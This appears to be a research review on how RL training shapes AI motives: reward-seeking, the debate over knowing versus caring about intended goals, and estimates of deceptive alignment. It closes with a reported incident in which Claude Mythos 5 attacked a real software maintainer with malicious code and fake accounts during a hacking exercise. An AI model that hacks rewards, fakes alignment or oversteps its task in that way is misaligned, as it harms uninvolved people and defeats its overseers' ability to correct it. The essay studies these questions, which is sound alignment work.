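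Training a model to cheat made it follow the grader's preferences more in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward hack. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

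### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Trainers usually vary the tasks to stop a model from relying on a proxy, but variety may encourage reward-seeking, because tracking the grader is useful in almost every task. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of this. Each time an AI attempts a task, it either reasons about reward or uses a local method that suits that environment. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common, and the AI gets better at an approach the more it uses it. Some of this learning transfers to other environments, especially similar ones.

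With only one environment, reward-seeking often loses to the local method. Both can eventually earn full reward, and once they do, training no longer favors either. Reward-seeking therefore has to take over before the local method catches up, by earning more at the start or improving faster.

A rough count shows what changes with more environments. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, divided equally among its environments. It reasons about reward in 1% of them, tries to help the user in 10%, and uses a local method in the rest. If practice with the two general motives transfers perfectly and practice with local methods doesn't transfer at all, each environment benefits from this many attempts:

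| Number of environments | Its own local method | Reward-seeking | Helping the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 10 | 100 |

Reward-seeking overtakes the local methods at about 90 environments. If the model had reasoned about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, this would have taken about 900 environments. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off, in which the number of environments needed grows as a power of how rare reward-seeking is at first. On this account, developers who keep adding new kinds of task can't rely on reward-seeking's initial rarity to stop it from taking over.

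The count keeps the total number of attempts fixed, so each local method gets less practice and falls behind. A developer who also made training longer could prevent some of that.

The toy model depends on some strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to get more reward on average than local methods at the start, and it has to transfer at least as well. The model also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help when reasoning about reward, which *Physics of RL* says is probably unrealistic. The paper predicts that allowing such help would make reward-seeking win more easily, since a reward-seeker could use everything the local methods had learned.

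A commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that reward-seeking may not be worth learning if it depends on local skill. Knowing that a grader rewards correct proofs doesn't help much with writing one, and thinking about the grader takes effort away from the proof. Another commenter suggested that motives tied to a particular setting might make the best strategies there easier to notice. *Physics of RL* proposes settling such questions by building language models with known starting odds and skills, then checking whether RL changes them as the equations predict. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

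### More than one concept of reward

"Reward" can be as ambiguous as "diamond". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several goals that would earn high reward throughout training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. One agent might want a high reward for the whole episode, while another might care only about the rewards that follow its current action. When a single reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models, the two behave identically. A third might want to be the one doing the work after deployment, and would give up reward if that improved its chances.

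Redwood Research proposes a way to tell some of these motives apart. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. An agent that only wants reward for the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers won't deploy it afterwards. An agent that wants influence after deployment should behave well. The test fails if the AI doesn't believe the offer, and training against the AIs that take it could make matters worse, because the AIs that remain might include agents that have learned to distrust such offers or that want influence more than reward.

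These goals also give little guidance in situations without a grader. Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeker might keep acting as if it were still in training, and so could behave quite normally. *Physics of RL* mentions a milder possibility, that the model might be guided by what a good grader would reward if there were one. But a model could also have weaker motives that become more influential once it believes nobody is scoring it.

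### When an intended motive can compete

Other motives besides reward-seeking can also work in every environment. In the table above, helping the user gets ten times as much practice as reward-seeking, however many environments there are. A commenter on *Physics of RL* made a similar point about skills: arithmetic transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. More varied environments should therefore favour broad motives over narrow ones, but variety doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over honesty or helpfulness.

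Reward-seeking has an advantage over these motives when the reward is wrong, as with the faulty test that made a well-meaning coding agent lose a point. When rewards are accurate, both kinds of motive earn the same, and in the toy models of starting odds, whichever was more common before RL then keeps or extends its lead. Reward-seeking can even do slightly worse, because the model has to work out what the grader will reward. That is hard when the grading is difficult to predict, and the extra reasoning lowers the model's reward if the developers penalize long answers.

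Inoculation prompting may help for a related reason. If the prompt permits an exploit, an agent that follows instructions can use the exploit too, so it no longer earns less reward than a reward-seeker. Redwood Research cites this as one reason fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

However, accurate rewards don't remove a reward-seeking motive that is already common. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model can behave identically throughout training, in which case there is nothing to penalize. Puria (2026) makes the same distinction between actions and motives in *Puria's Shortform*, and argues that developers should be clearer about which of the two a change to training is meant to affect.

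OpenAI's experiment with health conversations shows that rewarding good behaviour in one area can improve behaviour in many others, as we would expect if the model had learned a general intended motive. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with new data. The open model gpt-oss-20b improved in subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests, and became better at resisting prompts that gave it a bad character. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or because they had less room to improve.

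Neither experiment shows whether the models acquired such a motive or a wish to please careful graders. The documents that Højmark and colleagues used could help answer this. Researchers could teach one of these models that its grader now rewards finishing tasks at any cost while its developers still want honesty, then check whether it keeps its promises.

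## Does a model that understands the intended goal early come to adopt it?

In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 usually followed its grader even when it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Writers on AI risk have long argued about how much it helps if an AI knows what people want, and pretraining has made the question more pressing.

### Knowing and caring

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, published the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was responding to the common reassurance that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also realize that people who ask for happiness don't want a permanent drip of dopamine. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would realize this, but he argued that the knowledge would affect its actions only if its goals already referred to what people meant. Its programmers would have to set those goals before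 it was intelligent enough to help, and if they made a mistake, the AI would have no reason to correct it by the time it understood it.

Ten years later, Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that language models should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. The argument concerned value identification, a problem that lies between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. Solving it requires an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns roughly how good an ordinary person would judge it to be. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't supply this function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people intended by their instructions. Barnett did not claim that MIRI's researchers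 had expected AIs to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected specifying human values to be hard. Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. On Barnett's reading, MIRI had expected two difficulties, specifying human values and getting an AI to pursue them, and the first had turned out easier than MIRI thought.

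Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied that they had never doubted an AI would understand the intended goal. Yudkowsky distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the preferences. Bensinger added that the broom in the story understands the word "fill", but that even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that stays harmless when a powerful system pursues it as far as it can.

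One commenter tried to frame the disagreement in terms of how long a program's description of human values has to be. If human values are complicated, nobody will get them into an AI by luck, but a program could now refer to them in one short line that tells it to ask GPT what is good. Another commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short. Programmers could always have asked a person, so being able to ask a model solves the problem only if someone can also make a powerful AI act on the answer.

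Soares also doubted that good answers to moral dilemmas identify the right target. In almost every ordinary dilemma, what people value matches what they would give a thumbs-up, but the two differ when a powerful system searches for outcomes that earn a thumbs-up. This is the same problem as in the vault example, with values in place of the diamond. Some of the disagreement was also about words. Barnett meant ordinary people's judgements, while MIRI's researchers often meant the conclusions people would reach after much longer reflection. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second.

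The reply shows that a correct answer doesn't prove a motive, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked one. One participant asked how anyone could know that the model only predicted human preferences, since that is also a claim about its internal workings. In a separate post, Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but found it more plausible that its training had generalized the way one would expect from a person. Another commenter was willing to grant that current models care about people's wishes, but thought the hard part was making that motive last in new situations, alongside any other motives, and under much stronger optimization.

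### What early understanding changes

Bensinger's 2013 essay assumed that an AI would come to understand people only when it was already too powerful to correct, so its programmers couldn't use that understanding to build it. Yudkowsky seems to have expected something similar. In 2010 he praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. In a comment that Barnett quotes, Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Bensinger has also criticized the essay for assuming that programmers could write an AI's goals by hand.

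Pretraining reverses the order, because a base model that can barely carry out a task may already have a usable idea of what its trainers mean by honesty. The trainers can describe the goal to the model in words, use a second model to grade its behaviour against a written description, or have it reason in text that they can read. The programmers in Bensinger's essay had none of these options. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits used a second model as a grader, and Anthropic's constitution documents rely on the model already understanding words such as "honest".

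These methods let trainers try to connect the model's understanding of the intended goal to the model's own goals while they can still correct mistakes. The strongest argument that training will make this connection comes from a writer discussing deception.

### The case for less than 1%

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model with some other goal realizes it is in training and behaves well so it can pursue that goal later, when nobody can correct it. DavidW, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of this at less than 1% by default for transformative AI, meaning AI that would drastically change the world. The estimate assumes that developers build it by pretraining a model and then training it with human feedback on varied tasks.

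A deceptively aligned model needs a goal about the world that extends beyond the current training episode, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting. It must also understand what its trainers want and how its present behaviour will affect its later training. DavidW argues that these properties would have to develop in an unlikely order.

Pretraining data includes a lot of text about following directions and about ethics, so the model learns the concepts that make up the intended goal. But pretraining scores each prediction separately and doesn't reward making a worse prediction now for a later benefit. The model should therefore reach reinforcement learning with the right concepts but without long-term goals.

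RL adjusts the weights in whatever direction would most improve results on the current batch of tasks. Extending the model's goal slightly further into the future doesn't yet make deception worthwhile, since the model would still be in training at the end of that period, and the longer-term goal may distract it from the current task. DavidW concludes that small updates won't lead towards a very long-term goal. Whenever pursuing a proxy reduces the model's reward, updates can redirect the model towards the intended goal. It already understands that goal, so building and maintaining a separate one would be unnecessary.

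The model's understanding doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its goal is its best idea of what the trainers want, and that idea is slightly wrong. The model can't hide the error, because it hasn't detected it. When the error lowers its reward, training improves the idea and the goal together. By contrast, a model whose goal is to make paperclips has separate concepts for its goal and its trainers' wishes, so it can keep learning about their wishes, and use what it learns to behave well, while its goal stays the same.

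DavidW's estimate of a less-than-1% chance of deceptive alignment excludes models that seek reward directly, since they have no need to feign interest in it. The estimate is therefore compatible with a high chance of reward-seeking, and the finding that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader doesn't refute the argument. DavidW also limits the argument to subjects with plenty of pretraining data and notes that robotics may not be one of them. The argument would apply to the diamond robot only if pretraining had taught the robot about diamonds.

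### Could pretraining supply the wrong goal too?

The premise that pretraining teaches the intended concepts is reasonably well supported for simple moral distinctions, but much less so for contested ideas such as human benefit. The premise that it teaches only concepts is harder to defend. A critic asked why a network that learns ethics from the internet couldn't also learn to pursue goals, and acquire a proxy goal, before it understood what its trainers wanted.

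DavidW replied that a model can understand goal-directed thinking without adopting it, just as people who reject a moral theory can still understand it. A pretrained model might have something like the goal of predicting the next token, but that goal is short-sighted and wouldn't make sense once RL began. The old goal would then fade before a new one settled, and the model would already have the concepts for the intended goal during that period. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, also considered pretraining unlikely to produce deception because the objective "just predict the world" is so simple, but cautioned that prediction can still be quite complex.

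This answers the worry that prediction *rewards* a model for having long-term goals, but a model could still learn to imitate people who have them. To predict a novel about a decades-long revenge, a model has to keep track of a character who gives up present comfort for a distant aim. If Marks and colleagues are right that posttraining selects among characters like these, RL could make an existing character more likely, along with whatever that character wants, without having to build a long-term goal in small steps. Nobody has shown that such an imitated aim persists as a model's own motive through a long training run, but the argument from small updates doesn't rule it out.

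One reviewer was too unsure what it means for a language model to have goals to estimate how likely it is to understand the intended goal before it starts pursuing any. Understanding almost certainly comes first if models start pursuing goals only in response to RL, but it may not if they already pursue good predictions early in pretraining.

Critics also thought that models would learn about their own situation sooner than DavidW expected. One pointed out that GPT-3 already had some understanding of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Another imagined an AI that helps developers train other models and infers that its own training works the same way. DavidW accepted that the basic concepts would be present but expected a model to need further training before it could apply them to itself. Since then, o3 and later models have reasoned about graders, which makes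 a long delay look less likely, although knowing that a grader exists requires much less than planning around future updates.

One critic suggested that a model might suddenly develop long-term goals, much as a person who rarely thinks about the distant future might be persuaded that it matters enormously. The critic also expected competition to push developers to train AIs on long-term objectives. DavidW agreed about the competition but thought developers would start with shorter tasks, which would give reward time to attach to the intended goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes long-term goals that arise because they lead a model to perform well in training for strategic reasons from those that arise independently of that, for example from long tasks. The argument from small updates mainly concerns the first kind.

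The argument depends most on the premise that reward will correct a proxy. Reward can do this only if training includes cases where a model with the proxy would act differently from one with the intended goal. DavidW reasons that believers in deceptive alignment must accept that such cases exist, since a model whose goal never conflicted with its training would have no reason to deceive. DavidW also finds it hard to imagine a proxy that would fit perfectly across varied tasks. But "what a careful grader would accept" fits every label, including the mistaken ones. A model with that goal may count as a reward-seeker and so fall outside the estimate, but it would still lack the goal its trainers intended.

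The argument is more promising when the proxy occasionally fails. Warstadt and colleagues showed that a few examples separating a superficial feature from the intended one can be enough to switch a well-pretrained language model to the intended one. So early understanding can let trainers correct a model with few examples, provided that they include the right cases and do so before the model learns to hide its goal.

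A figure below 1% also depends on how the steps are related. Suppose, for illustration, that deception requires three developments, each with a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. But if a single cause, such as pretraining on stories about scheming AIs, tends to produce all three, the chance could be close to 20%. Carlsmith gave a probability of roughly 25% for scheming if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. His estimate differs from DavidW's mainly because they disagree about how goals form. They also assume different conditions, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

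### Holding a goal, pointing to it and faking it

Hubinger and colleagues described three ways in which a system can come to fit its training objective. In internalization, the objective becomes part of the system's own goal. A diamond robot would then have its own standard for what counts as a diamond. In corrigible alignment, the system's goal points to whatever its world model identifies as the training objective. ("Corrigible" more often means willing to accept correction.) This robot's goal is whatever its trainers are rewarding, and it has learned that they are rewarding diamonds. In deceptive alignment, the robot's goal is chandeliers, but it uses the same knowledge to work out how to behave until training ends.

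All three walk up to diamonds during training. If the trainers announced that they now wanted sapphires, the robot with the internalized goal would keep looking for diamonds, and the corrigible one would switch to sapphires. The deceptive one would also switch, as long as it expected further training.

Pretraining makes the first two harder to tell apart. In Turner's story, reward links the robot's behaviour to a concept of diamond that it already has. Its goal then refers to a concept in its world model, but the concept is diamonds rather than the trainers' wishes, so this robot wouldn't switch to sapphires either. For honesty, the same difference is between a model that cares about not misleading people and one that cares about doing whatever its developers currently call honest.

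A rich world model reduces the information needed to specify a goal. If a network has a million separate concepts, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Specifying what a diamond is from scratch, in terms of pixels, would take vastly more. This is the best general reason to expect a pretrained network to use the intended concept. But deception also takes less information to specify, since the network already has concepts of its trainers' objective, of training, and of many other goals it could adopt.

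Deception may even take fewer bits to specify than the intended goal. The trainers need one particular concept out of the million, whereas a deceptive model could have any of many long-term goals and behave equally well in training. If 1,000 of the concepts could serve as such goals, picking out *some* member of that group takes only about 10 bits. Under a rule that halves a solution's probability for every extra bit, the group as a whole would be about 1,000 times as likely as the intended goal. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) makes a similar argument for the case where training finds much the same solution regardless of the order in which the model learns things.

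This advantage could easily disappear, though. A deceptive model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep doing so, which takes extra computation. Carlsmith counts this as a reason to expect less scheming. In the invented example, 10 more bits of machinery for the strategy would cancel the advantage. Training also adjusts one network step by step, rather than drawing solutions at random according to their length.

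When order does matter, Hubinger worried that a corrigible model could turn deceptive while it is still refining its pointer to the intended goal, from "what gets praise" to "what my trainers want" to what they would want in odd cases. Each refinement changes the model's behaviour in fewer situations, so training pushes less and less strongly for it. A model that turns deceptive gets all of those cases right at once, which leaves little for training to correct. DavidW would reply that the pointer is good enough before the model is capable of deception. That reply has the same weakness as Turner's proposal, because it depends on early goals lasting. If long training erases the effects of order, it no longer matters much that understanding came first.

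### A model that attacked and knew better

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

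The model had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise, so it might not have realized that the maintainer was a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the task in a simulation without internet access. Models on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

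With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that this would harm real people. For some of them, the result depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

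This is strong evidence that a model can have the relevant understanding, state it when asked, and act against it. It also weakens Barnett's expectation that good conduct in conversation will generalize naturally, at least for long and difficult tasks. In Barnett's terms, the function that identifies bad outcomes was available from the same model that carried on with the attack. Sixteen additions about the maintainer stopped none of the attacks, while an explicit prohibition stopped most of them, so this model seems to have responded much more to limits on its task than to the harm itself.

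It is less clear that Mythos 5 knew and didn't care when it acted. The answers came from separate copies of the conversation, where a question had drawn attention to the maintainer. Models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. The concept may often have had no influence because nothing in the task brought it up. A person who cares about strangers doesn't need to be reminded not to attack them, so this would still be a failure of motivation in practice, but it might have a different remedy.

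Pursuing the task also seems to have affected what the model concluded. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the exercise must have a solution and no responsible designer would let it depend on attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments, all of which favoured continuing. In runs with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 also became more likely, as the task went on, to answer that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task.

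If so, training may not be able to rely on a model's early understanding of the goal. A model that learns to finish tasks regardless of the consequences can keep a good concept of harm but learn to conclude that it doesn't apply, much as the constitution-trained models did with the home-made knife. But the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so they couldn't trace the behaviour to pretraining or RL. The behaviour also isn't evidence of deceptive alignment. They think the model was probably trying to complete the assigned task, which requires no hidden long-term goal.

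Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In a broader set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, according to its written reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better motives.
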